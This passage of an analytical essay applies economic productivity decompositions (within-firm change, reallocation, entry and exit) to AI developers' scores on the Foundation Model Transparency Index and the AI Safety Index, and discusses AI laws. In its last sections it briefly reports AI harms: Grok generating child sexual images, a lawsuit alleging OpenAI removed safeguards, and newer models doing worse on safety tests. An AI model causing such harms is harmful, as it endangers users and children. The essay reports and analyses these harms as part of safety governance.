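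The second error is less of a worry for AI, since losing customers doesn't in itself raise a developer's safety score. The first error has a close equivalent in AI. When a user switches from a developer that scores 50 to one that scores 70, the industry's average rises by the same amount whether the user wants recipes or help with a dangerous experiment. If a million people who want recipes switch, the average rises but harm hardly changes. People who want harmful help have a reason to switch to the lower-scoring developer instead.

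### How newcomers affect the firms they don't replace

A new firm can also raise the scores of firms that stay in business. In *The Effects of Entry on Incumbent Innovation and Productivity*, Aghion, Blundell and colleagues (2009) tested this in British industry. They looked at how the productivity and patents of existing firms changed after foreign firms set up new sites.

Their theory predicts two opposite reactions. A firm close to the world's best technology can survive a strong newcomer by innovating, so the threat makes it try harder. A firm far behind expects to lose whatever it does, so the threat makes innovation less worthwhile. The economists estimated an equation of this form:

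$$\Delta LP = \beta_1 E + \beta_2 D + \beta_3\,(E\times D) + \dots$$

Here $\Delta LP$ is the growth of an establishment's output per worker, $E$ is foreign entry into its industry in the previous year, and $D$ is how far the industry lags behind its American counterpart. The dots stand for controls, including trade, competition and lasting differences between establishments. One more unit of entry changes growth by $\beta_1+\beta_3 D$. If the theory is right, $\beta_1$ is positive and $\beta_3$ is negative, so entry helps less as the gap widens.

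Foreign firms may avoid entering industries whose local firms are about to get stronger, which would hide some of the benefit of entry. Aghion and colleagues therefore relied on entry that resulted from policy changes. The EU's Single Market Programme, British privatisations and rulings by the UK competition authority all made entry easier in some industries and years than in others.

Consistent with the theory, entry led to faster productivity growth and more patents in industries close to the frontier, but not in those that lagged. The same reforms could have affected existing firms in other ways, for example by increasing imports, so the method doesn't rule out other explanations. The economists controlled for imports and profitability, and found similar effects when they allowed for firms' performance to influence both. *Entry and Productivity Growth*, an earlier study of the same reforms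 by Aghion, Blundell and colleagues, found that existing British firms' productivity grew faster when foreign firms employed a larger share of an industry's workers.

A decomposition would count all of this as within-firm change. A government that decided newcomers didn't matter because the entry term was small could also lose part of the within-firm gain.

The British firms innovated because a more productive competitor could take their customers. A safer AI developer poses that threat only where customers choose on safety, so it may not have the same effect on its rivals. A more capable developer poses the threat almost everywhere, and its rivals may respond by releasing models sooner. Developers far behind on safety might also stop competing on it and offer lower prices or fewer restrictions instead.

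### Two accounts of American steel

In the American steel industry, the accounting of productivity growth differs greatly from its causal history. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan attributed 93 percent of the growth in steelmakers' output per hour between 1977 and 1987 to continuing plants. But Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2015), in *Reallocation and Technology*, trace much of the industry's improvement to the arrival of a new kind of plant.

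That plant was the minimill, which melts scrap in an electric furnace. The older integrated mills, which have to be much larger, make iron from ore and coke in a blast furnace and then turn it into steel. An integrated mill can't convert to the new technology, so minimills could spread only by opening, growing and taking business from the older mills. Minimills started with cheap products such as the bars that strengthen concrete. Their share of hot-rolled bar production rose from 24 percent in 1977 to 81 percent in 2002.

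The industry's multifactor productivity rose by 22 percent between 1963 and 2002. The table divides that gain using figures from Collard-Wexler and De Loecker's 2013 manuscript.

| Source of the gain | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Business moving from integrated mills to minimills | 23 |
| Minimills becoming more productive | 28 |
| Business moving among integrated mills, including openings and closures | 30 |
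| Integrated mills improving | 19 |

The first figure is higher in the published summary, at a third. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker attribute 81 percent of the gain, the sum of the first three rows, to minimills.

The two studies disagree mostly because they address different questions. They also measure productivity differently. Integrated mills shed so many workers that the average steelworker's mill shrank from 7,000 employees in 1980 to 4,000 in 1985, which raised output per hour at plants that stayed open. But the difference in measures explains little of the disagreement, because Foster and colleagues also attributed 87 percent of the growth in the industry's multifactor productivity to continuing plants.

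The length of the period matters more, because mills take decades to build, grow and close. Foster and colleagues looked at only one decade. When Collard-Wexler and De Loecker applied a standard split to the whole period, within-plant change accounted for 43 percent, reallocation for 42 percent and net entry for 15 percent.

The studies also classify the same mills differently. A minimill that opened in 1970 was a continuing plant by 1977. Foster and colleagues count its later progress as within-plant change, while Collard-Wexler and De Loecker credit it to the new technology. Almost all the productivity growth among minimills happened within plants in this way.

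Minimills also changed which integrated mills survived. As minimills took over the market for bars, the integrated mills that made bars tended to close, leaving those that made sheet steel, which were more productive. In a sample of 78 integrated mills, those that made only sheet in 1963 were 31 percentage points more likely to be open in 2002 than those that made none. When the economists control for each mill's capital and productivity, the difference falls to 22 points and could be due to chance.

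The 81 percent figure is probably too high, because it counts all the movement of business among integrated mills as an effect of minimills. Imports were growing too, and the economists estimate that foreign competition could explain up to a third of the industry's productivity growth. Even without the movement among integrated mills, minimills account for half of the gain.

Petrin and Levinsohn's objection matters little here. Their method attributes 67 percent of the growth in steel to plants' own efficiency and 33 percent to reallocation, compared with 71 and 29 percent in a standard snapshot split. Knowing what caused the changes affects the conclusions far more than measuring them differently.

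An official in 1987 who saw the 93 percent figure might have chosen to help the old mills modernise and ignore new ones. If that had kept minimills out, the industry would have lost much of its later improvement. But the official could still have relied on existing companies. About 9 percent of steel firms owned both kinds of mill, and these firms made 43 percent of the industry's output. So some of what looks like replacement among plants was reform within companies.

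### How copying and growth produce the same curve

Steel companies couldn't convert an old mill, but an AI developer can copy a rival's safety practice. A practice can spread through an industry at exactly the same pace whether other firms copy it or the firms already using it grow.

Let $x$ be the share of the industry's business at firms that use the practice. First suppose that no firm changes what it does, but the business of users grows at rate $g_1$ and that of the others at rate $g_0$. The users' share then rises at a rate equal to the gap between their growth and the industry's:

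$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x\left[g_1 - \big(x g_1 + (1-x)g_0\big)\right] = x(1-x)(g_1-g_0)$$

Now suppose instead that every firm grows at the same rate, but firms sometimes look at one another, and look more often at bigger firms. A firm without the practice sees a user with probability $x$, and copies it at rate $c_1$. A firm with the practice sees a non-user with probability $1-x$, and drops the practice at rate $c_0$. The change in $x$ is the business of firms that adopt minus that of firms that give up:

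$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (1-x)\,x\,c_1 - x\,(1-x)\,c_0 = x(1-x)(c_1-c_0)$$

Both are forms of the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. If the difference in brackets is 0.5 a year, the practice takes 4.4 years to go from 10 to 50 percent of the industry in either case.

The curve alone doesn't show whether copying or growth produced it. Records of individual firms do, because copying appears as within-firm change and growth as reallocation. The distinction matters because buyers can speed up growth by choosing careful firms, while careful firms can speed up copying by publishing their methods. Copying also doesn't inherently favor safe practices. Firms copy what seems profitable or what officials seem to want, and if $c_0$ is larger than $c_1$, the practice disappears.

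### How safety frameworks spread

The safety frameworks that AI developers publish are a good example of a practice that spread quickly.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, promise the White House that they will test models before release |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| 27 October 2023 | Six companies publish safety policies at the British government's request, shortly before its AI summit |
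| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a trial version of its Preparedness Framework |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft and Amazon publish frameworks, and xAI publishes a draft, around the time of the Paris summit |

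Existing developers adopted the frameworks, so a decomposition would count nearly all of this as within-firm change. It wouldn't show why they did it.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI and Google DeepMind copied Anthropic's policy, which came first. Their policies share its basic design, in which precautions depend on test results. Amodei also claims that rivals adopt Anthropic's practices.

But the developers had other reasons to act at about the same time. Several had already promised the White House that they would test their models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had helped develop the idea behind Anthropic's policy and recommended it to the whole industry. The British government then asked companies for their policies. The cluster of frameworks in February 2025 looks more like a response to the Paris deadline than copying, because copying would have spread them out more.

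Nobody has separated these influences, which would be hard because every leading developer could see Anthropic's policy and faced pressure from the same governments. Anthropic probably supplied much of the design, while governments had more influence on when the later companies published. If so, a campaigner who wants the next practice to spread needs both a developer willing to go first and officials willing to set a date.

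Developers can also copy each other in weakening safety commitments. Once one developer weakens a pledge to pause, its rivals can point to that when they weaken theirs, as several have done.

### Closing the wrong firm

Reform and replacement can also interfere with each other. Markets and regulators judge firms on their current performance, which predicts future performance well only if firms stay much the same. In *Myopia of Selection*, Levinthal and Posen (2007) simulated organisations that learn while competition removes the weak ones, and found that adaptation can make selection less effective. An organisation that searches widely for a better way of working may do worse at first than one that makes small, safe improvements, so it is more likely to fail before the search succeeds.

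Suppose one AI developer scores 60 for safety and gains one point a year. Another scores 50 but is rebuilding its testing and gains six points a year. After one year they score 61 and 56, so a regulator that closes the lower-scoring developer will close the second. If both had stayed open, they would have scored 65 and 80 after five years.

The structural inertia that makes organisations hard to reform also makes replacing them more reliable. If Hannan and Freeman are right that organisations rarely change their core features, a bad score now is good evidence that an organisation will keep scoring badly. If organisations change easily, closing the worst one is less certain to help, although it is also less necessary.

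Copying also weakens selection by narrowing the differences between firms. If every developer adopts the best one's practices, customers gain little by switching, which is a good outcome if developers actually follow them. If developers copy only the documents, ratings that rely on documents will show little difference between firms that behave very differently, and customers who want to leave a careless developer won't know which developers are careless.

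A regulator can reduce the risk of closing an improving firm by giving it a deadline and measuring its progress. But a firm that doesn't intend to change gets the same extra time, which is a serious problem if its models are dangerous.

### Rules that treat new and old producers differently

Many environmental laws are stricter for new equipment than for old. This seems reasonable, because building a clean plant usually costs less than cleaning up an existing one. The difference also suits existing firms, which have more influence on the law than firms that don't exist yet.

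Gruenspecht (1982), in *Differentiated Regulation*, concluded that tightening emissions standards for new American cars could raise total emissions for some years. The tighter standards made new cars more expensive, so people kept their old ones, which polluted far more, for longer.

Suppose a town has 100 old cars that each emit 10 units of pollution a year, and its drivers replace ten of them every year with new cars that emit 3. After a year, the town's cars emit 930 units. Now suppose a new standard cuts the emissions of new cars to 1 unit, but raises the price so much that drivers replace only seven old cars a year. Emissions after a year are then 937 units. For the first eleven years, emissions are higher than they would have been without the standard, and after that they are permanently lower.

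*Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2006) argued that the problem affects many American rules, including those for power stations. These rules slow the replacement of old plants, raise the cost of reducing pollution and may leave the air dirtier for a time. They can also discourage reform. Under the Clean Air Act, an old power station could lose its exemption if its owner made a major modification, so some owners had a reason to patch up old equipment instead of improving it.

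Such rules make it expensive to open a new plant, so an industry under them would have little entry and exit. A researcher who studied that industry might mistake this effect of the law for evidence that replacement doesn't work.

### Who has to comply with AI laws

American AI laws tend to do the opposite, because they exempt small developers, many of which are new. The EU's law bases its requirements on the model rather than the size of the company, but it gives developers of older models more time to comply.

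| Law | Models covered | Who has the main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Presumed to pose "systemic risk" if trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Any company that puts such a model on the European market | Since 2 August 2025 for new models; from 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |

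In all three laws, the number of operations measures the computing used in training. California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks. California also gives smaller developers of such models some duties, including reporting serious incidents. The EU requires companies to assess and reduce the risks of the largest models, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

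The American laws affect existing large developers mainly by reforming them. The fixed costs of complying are small for a company with $500 million in revenue, so few developers should shrink or close because of them. The laws also leave entry cheap, so more newcomers may start with weak precautions. A company that triples its revenue every year goes from $50 million to $500 million in just over two years and then has to comply. A decomposition could therefore show entry lowering the average level of precaution at first and within-firm change raising it later, even if the laws worked as intended.

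Some customers may also switch to exempt developers if the rules make large ones slower or more expensive. Suppose large developers have 95 percent of the market and score 60, while exempt ones have 5 percent and score 40, for an average of 59. The law then raises the large developers' score to 64. If nobody switches, the average rises to 62.8. If the exempt developers' share grows to 8 percent, the average rises to about 62.1, so switching reduces the gain by less than a point.

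The exemption matters more for catastrophic risks, because a developer doesn't need much revenue to train a dangerous model. If Safe Superintelligence trained a model above California's computing threshold but sold very little, it wouldn't have to publish a framework. The EU's test is better on this point because it ignores revenue, but the EU's main duties depend on a company putting the model on the European market. Both computing thresholds will also miss a larger number of dangerous models if developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing.

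The EU's extra time for older models resembles the exemption for old cars, and it gives companies some reason to keep selling the older models. The effect is probably small, because developers replace models much faster than drivers replace cars. GPT-4o, for example, lasted less than two years in ChatGPT.

Rules that require long tests before a new model's release could have a larger effect if they exempt models already in use. Each month of testing keeps users on the old model for another month, which is harmful if the new model is safer but is the purpose of the rule if the new model is more dangerous. A regulator can't know which is true until the tests are done, but it could limit the damage by also testing the models already on sale.

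## What the scores of AI developers show

Researchers have scored many of the same AI developers at more than one date, in two separate indexes. The scores go back only to 2023, but that is enough to try the formulas on these developers. The splits below are original calculations from the published scores. Neither index team seems to have published its own split, and neither has checked these.

### What the two indexes measure

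The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on what they tell the public. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other products build on, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers at Stanford and other universities ask 100 yes-or-no questions about each developer and its main model, and each yes earns a point. The questions cover what goes into building the model, such as training data and computing power; the model itself, including how the developer tested it for risks; and what happens once people are using it. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports the second edition, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports the third.

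Two team members score every answer separately. In 2025 they agreed on 89 percent of the 1,300 answers and settled the rest by discussion. Developers can then object or disclose more, which raised the 2025 scores by almost 10 points on average. A company that assigns staff to respond can therefore gain points without changing how it builds its models.

A developer gets a point for publishing its risk tests whether the results are reassuring or alarming, so a high score doesn't prove that a model is safe. IBM's score of 95 in 2025 is the highest in the index's history, but it was for Granite 3.3, which belongs to a family of fairly small models. IBM estimates that the 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model cost about $10 million.

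The AI Safety Index, from the Future of Life Institute, comes closer to measuring safety itself. The institute's staff gather public documents, news reports, benchmark results and survey answers. A panel of outside experts then grades each company from A+ to F in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities), governance, and information sharing. The institute converts the letters into numbers (4 for an A, 2 for a C, 0 for an F) and averages them. The Winter 2025 edition uses evidence up to 8 November 2025, and the Summer 2026 edition uses evidence up to 3 June 2026.

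Reviewers decide for themselves how much each piece of evidence matters, and some grade only certain domains. They also depend on what companies choose to publish. The institute says it can't assess what companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose it. This protection is probably one of the most expensive precautions a developer can take, so the index may miss some of the largest differences between companies.

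Seven developers appear in the December 2025 editions of both indexes, which rank them in a fairly similar order. The rank correlation is 0.71, where 1 would mean the same order. The main exception is xAI, which came last of the seven for transparency and fourth for safety. The agreement is only weak evidence that either index is right, since both reward companies for publishing information.

### The fall in transparency scores

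The average transparency score fell from 57.9 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025. The researchers scored nine developers in both years.

| Developer | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| **Average** | **55.3** | **49.2** |

Wan and colleagues give lower figures for Anthropic and Meta in one passage, but only the ones shown here fit the average they report.

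Four developers have scores only for 2025: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), Midjourney (14) and xAI (14). Five have scores only for 2024: the group behind the coding model StarCoder (85), Aleph Alpha (75), Microsoft (62), Stability AI (58) and Adept (33).

With equal weights, each developer's share is 1/14 in 2024 and 1/13 in 2025. The newcomers averaged 21.5, so in the Melitz-Polanec formula they contribute

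$$\tfrac{4}{13}\,(21.5-49.2) = -8.5$$

The departing developers averaged 62.6, which was above the survivors' average at the time, so their departure contributes

$$\tfrac{5}{14}\,(55.3-62.6) = -2.6$$

The survivors' own fall accounts for the other 6.1 points. The table adds the same calculation for the previous pair of editions.

| Part | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors | +18.9 | −6.1 |
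| Newcomers | −0.3 | −8.5 |
| Departures | +2.4 | −2.6 |
| Total | +20.9 | −17.2 |

A developer that joins an index may already have been in the market, so it would be wrong, or at least far too strong, to conclude from the right-hand column that the industry became less transparent mainly because secretive developers replaced open ones.

The list of scored developers changed for reasons other than firms entering or leaving the market. Among the additions, the researchers had already asked xAI for a report in 2024, and the Midjourney model they scored in 2025 was version 7. Among the developers no longer scored, Microsoft declined to take part in 2025 and Stability AI didn't reply. The 2025 edition also left out developers that aren't companies, which may explain why the StarCoder group is missing, since it included an open scientific collaboration.

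By a rough calculation, nearly half of the reported decline could come from scoring the four newcomers for the first time. If the researchers had also scored them in 2024, and had given them the same marks as in 2025, the 2024 average would have been 49.8 instead of 57.9. The fall to 40.7 would then have been about 9 points instead of 17.

The newcomers also faced a harder process. In 2024 all 14 developers wrote their own reports, but in 2025 only seven did, and the researchers had to compile the other six from public sources. The seven that wrote their own averaged 54. The other six, which were the four newcomers, Anthropic and Mistral, averaged 25. Anthropic and Mistral averaged 32 between them, so the newcomers trailed those two by about 10 points, compared with 28 for the survivors as a whole. Two companies are a very small comparison group, but the gap seems to have as much to do with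 whether a company wrote its own report as with whether it is new.

### Stricter questions

The fall in the survivors' scores is hard to interpret for a different reason. The researchers rewrote most of the questions for 2025. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 came from changing, splitting or merging old ones, and 9 stayed the same. Many became stricter. For example, a developer used to get a point for loosely describing several things its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model for at a late stage. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that this was the first edition to update the original indicators.

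The new questions affect the survivors' part of the split much more than the others. If they lowered every developer's 2025 score by 10 points, the gap between newcomers and survivors that year wouldn't change, because both groups would lose the same amount. The gap between departing developers and survivors in 2024 wouldn't change either, because both groups answered the old questions. The whole 10 points would appear as a decline among survivors, so although their scores fell by 6.1 points, they would really have improved by almost 4.

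The other formulas separate the effect less clearly. Foster and colleagues' formula compares newcomers with the 2024 average, which came from easier questions, so it attributes 11.2 points of the fall to them instead of 8.5. The formulas differ in the same way as in Slovenia, but because scores were falling here, the older formula overstates newcomers' contribution to a fall instead of a rise.

The changes to the questions probably do not explain the whole decline. Some changes made points easier to earn. For example, a developer that lacks the information can now earn some points by saying so and naming the company that has it. IBM and Writer both raised their scores on the new questions. Some companies also disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024, but not in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation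 Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 percent of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74 percent the year before.

The researchers could settle much of this by scoring a few developers on both sets of questions, which would show how much the new set lowers scores on average. Until someone does that, the survivors' −6.1 isn't a reliable estimate of how much existing developers changed.

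### What happened when the questions stayed the same

The rise from 2023 to 2024 is easier to interpret because the researchers asked the same 100 questions both times. All eight developers scored in both years improved, by an average of 18.9 points, and their gains accounted for nearly all of the rise. The newcomers averaged 57.5 in 2024, less than a point below the other eight. Bommasani and colleagues published that comparison, which is the closest either index comes to separating developers' improvement from changes in which developers were scored.

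Cohere and Inflection left the index after 2023. The reported 2023 average of 37 implies that the two averaged about 27 or 28, so their departure raised the index average by 2 or 3 points. The newcomers' contribution would be a gain of 8.8 points under Foster and colleagues' formula, but it is a loss of 0.3 points under Melitz and Polanec's.

Most of this improvement came from asking developers for information directly. In 2023 the researchers relied on what they could find in public, whereas in 2024 they had developers fill in a report, which the team then published. Information that developers released for the first time in this process added 14.2 points to the average 2024 score. This supports the case for reform, but only for easy reforms. Writing down what a company already knows takes little effort, and some companies stopped doing it a year later, much as the Indian mills dropped half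 of their new practices.

Bommasani and colleagues also describe an earlier audit with a similar result. In 2017 researchers tested face recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii and found that they worked much less well for some demographic groups than for others. A year later all three had narrowed the gaps considerably, but two systems new to the audit, from Amazon and Kairos, had gaps about as large as those of the first three in 2017. A decomposition of those results would show survivors improving and newcomers holding the average back, probably because companies fix problems that somebody has publicly measured.

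If so, adding developers to an index could be a way to reform them, and a newcomer's low first score would be weak evidence of what it will do next. The researchers could test this by scoring DeepSeek, Alibaba, Midjourney and xAI again on the same questions.

### Replacing the model but not the company

In 2025 the researchers scored a different model from each of the nine surviving developers, such as Claude 4 instead of Claude 3 for Anthropic and Llama 4 instead of Llama 2 for Meta. This counts as within-firm change when the comparison is between companies. If models are compared instead, none survived. Fourteen left the index, 13 entered, and the entire fall of 17.2 points came from replacement. The Melitz-Polanec formula would not work for models, because it compares newcomers with survivors.

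Even a single company's score can change because it covers a different kind of product. Mistral's score fell from 55 in 2024 to 18 in 2025, the largest fall of any developer. The researchers scored Mistral 7B, which anyone could download, in 2024 and Mistral Medium 3, which the company offers only as a service, in 2025. Developers of downloadable models tend to disclose more about how they built them, so some of the fall may reflect the change of product. But the questions also changed, and Mistral didn't write its own report in 2025, so it is impossible to isolate the effect of the product.

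From 2023 to 2024, developers' scores rose by about the same amount whether or not they were scored on a new model. The three developers scored on the same model both times gained an average of 19.0 points, and the five scored on new models gained an average of 18.8. AI21 Labs gained 50 points with the same model, Jurassic-2, so its gain came from disclosing more about the model.

With so few companies, a single one can move the average a lot. Among the three developers with unchanged models, AI21 Labs pulled the average gain up, while Meta and OpenAI gained only 6 points and 1 point. The split for 2025 is just as sensitive to single companies. The survivors' average fell by 6.1 points, but it would have fallen by 10.8 without IBM and by only 2.3 without Mistral.

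The developers' ranking has also been unstable. Of the six with scores in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI were the two most transparent in 2023 and the two least transparent in 2025. A buyer who chose the most transparent supplier in 2023 would have had the least transparent one two years later. This weakens the case for replacing developers based on one year's scores.

### Safety scores from 2025 to 2026

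The Future of Life Institute changed its questions less. It added two indicators, one on safety incidents and one on military use, to the existing 35. It also added one company, Mistral.

| Developer | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
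| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | – |
| **Average** | **1.556** | **1.274** | **−0.282** |

With equal weights, the eight survivors account for 0.164 points of the fall and Mistral for the other 0.118. No company left.

Mistral, one of nine companies, accounts for over 40 percent of the decline. The transparency researchers had scored it two years earlier, so it counts as a survivor in their index and a newcomer in the institute's. The reverse is true of xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The institute includes at least one developer each from North America, Europe and Asia, and Mistral is the only European company in its index. If the institute had added Mistral six months earlier, the average would have started lower and fallen less.

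The next edition could mislead in the opposite direction. DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose its companies, but the institute kept it for one more edition because DeepSeek continues to invest in advanced AI. Without DeepSeek, the Summer 2026 average would have been 1.375 instead of 1.274. If the institute drops DeepSeek next time, the formula will count this as an exit that raised the average, even though DeepSeek will still be releasing models.

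Among the companies graded in both editions, DeepSeek and xAI caused most of the fall. They lost 1.07 points between them, while the other six lost 0.24 in total. The scores of the three leaders hardly moved. OpenAI's overall grade dropped from C+ to C on a change of only 0.03 points, which is too small to mean much. Two of the eight reviewers from the winter edition had also left and one had joined, and a slightly harsher or kinder panel could account for differences of this size.

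The rankings exaggerated some of the movements. Axios reported that Meta had climbed from sixth place to fourth and that xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. But in the winter edition only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth, and xAI led Meta by 0.07. The changes in the two companies' scores are more informative, and large enough to need an explanation.

Part of the change in Meta's and xAI's scores comes from the survey. xAI answered the institute's questions for the winter edition but not the summer one, while Meta did the reverse. Answering is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, and the answers also give reviewers more to grade in other domains. Meta's grade for information sharing rose from D− to D+, which added about 0.1 points to its overall score, or nearly half of its gain. xAI's fell from C to D, which subtracted about 0.17 points, or a third of its loss.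 These figures are approximate because letter grades are rounded.

The survey doesn't account for all of the change in the two companies' scores. Meta had published a more detailed safety framework and done more internal and external testing. xAI's grades also fell for risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance, and one reviewer found "gaping holes" in how it assessed risks, including a lack of data on whether its models could do AI research. Meta seems to have improved and xAI to have got worse, though probably by less than their scores changed.

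An average hides this kind of difference. If Meta had gained 0.52 points and xAI had lost 0.52, the changes would have cancelled out, and the within-firm term would have shown no change even though both companies had changed a lot. With so few developers, the individual scores are more useful than the split.

### Weighting developers by use

Weighting developers equally is a poor guide to what a typical user experiences, because it counts Z.ai as much as OpenAI, whose ChatGPT still had nearly half of the users of AI assistants in May 2026. That figure covers only one company and one kind of use, and no published shares seem to cover all nine developers on the same basis at both dates. Wan and colleagues found that no company gives detailed statistics on how much people use its main model. The secrecy that the transparency index records therefore also prevents anyone from properly weighting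 the safety scores by use.

Hypothetical shares can still show how much the weights matter. Both cases below start from the same shares. Users move from OpenAI to Anthropic in one, and to cheaper models made by lower-scoring developers in the other.

| Developer | Share at start (%) | Share at end if Anthropic gains (%) | Share at end if low scorers gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50 | 40 | 40 |
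| Google DeepMind | 20 | 22 | 18 |
| Anthropic | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Meta | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| xAI | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Z.ai | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Mistral | – | 1 | 2 |

These results use the Diewert-Fox variant, which takes the shares into account, because the Melitz-Polanec formula would give a within-firm change of −0.164 whatever the shares were.

| Weights | Survivors changing | Reallocation | Entry | Total |
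|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | −0.164 | 0 | −0.118 | −0.282 |
| Hypothetical: Anthropic gains | −0.046 | +0.070 | −0.018 | +0.007 |
| Hypothetical: low scorers gain | −0.072 | −0.155 | −0.030 | −0.257 |

The second row doesn't quite add up because of rounding.

If Anthropic gains users, the average score rises very slightly, even though seven of the eight surviving developers scored lower and the newcomer scored worst. The developers that deteriorated most have few users in this case, and users moving between developers raises the average by more than the other changes lower it. If low scorers gain users instead, the average falls by almost as much as it does with equal weights, but mostly because users move. A campaigner who pressed developers to improve would then be addressing the smaller part of the fall.

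Weighting would also change the transparency results, probably for the worse. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the most widely used developers. Their average score fell 11 points, from 49.6 to 38.4, while the average for all nine survivors fell 6 points. The two companies that improved, IBM and Writer, sell mainly to businesses.

Even accurate user shares would miss people who download a model from Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek and run it on their own computers, where the developer can't see them. Weighting grades by user share also suits everyday harms better than catastrophic ones. In the case where Anthropic gains, xAI and DeepSeek together have 5 percent of users, so their failing grades barely affect the average.

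### Whether the scores follow real harm

These calculations are of little use unless a higher score means less harm. The safety index offers a partial check, because one of its six domains covers current harms. Reviewers grade that domain on benchmark results, protections such as watermarks and privacy, publicly reported incidents and military use, so the grade comes closer to measuring outcomes than those for domains that deal with policies and documents.

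The grade for current harms rose at Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, although their overall scores fell. Meta's grade fell from D+ to D−, even though better documents, testing and disclosure raised its overall score. Reviewers mentioned incidents involving sexual companion chatbots and a $375 million jury verdict against Meta over children's safety. Both new indicators belong to the current harms domain, so Meta's lower grade may partly reflect new questions about existing problems.

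xAI is a similar warning. The institute praised it in the winter edition for publishing a formal safety framework with numerical limits. It failed on current harms in both editions, and by the summer the reviewers were citing reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to generate sexual images of children on a large scale. They also described Grok 4 as "regressing", though the summary of their views gives no figures comparing it with earlier versions.

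Benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers run on every model, are also an incomplete measure of safety. Several reviewers pointed out that companies with strong benchmark results also had serious harms when people used their models. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over deaths they blame on chatbots, and one suit alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards over time. If so, ChatGPT became less safe in a way that a single test of one version would have missed. The institute calls benchmark performance a floor and expects its index to understate the full extent of harm.

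The best evidence would come from running the same safety tests on each new model and on the one it replaces. Little such evidence exists in a form that lets anyone compare developers. OpenAI's recent models are an exception. GPT-6 Astra did worse than its predecessors in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, and GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two of OpenAI's own tests.

Both findings show how quickly a company's score can go out of date when it releases several models a year. They came after the Summer 2026 grades, so they don't show that the reviewers misjudged OpenAI. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra also makes it harder to sum up the company in a single score, because its conduct may have been improving while its newest model was getting worse. In that case, a researcher would record progress when grading the company's practices but decline when testing the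 model.
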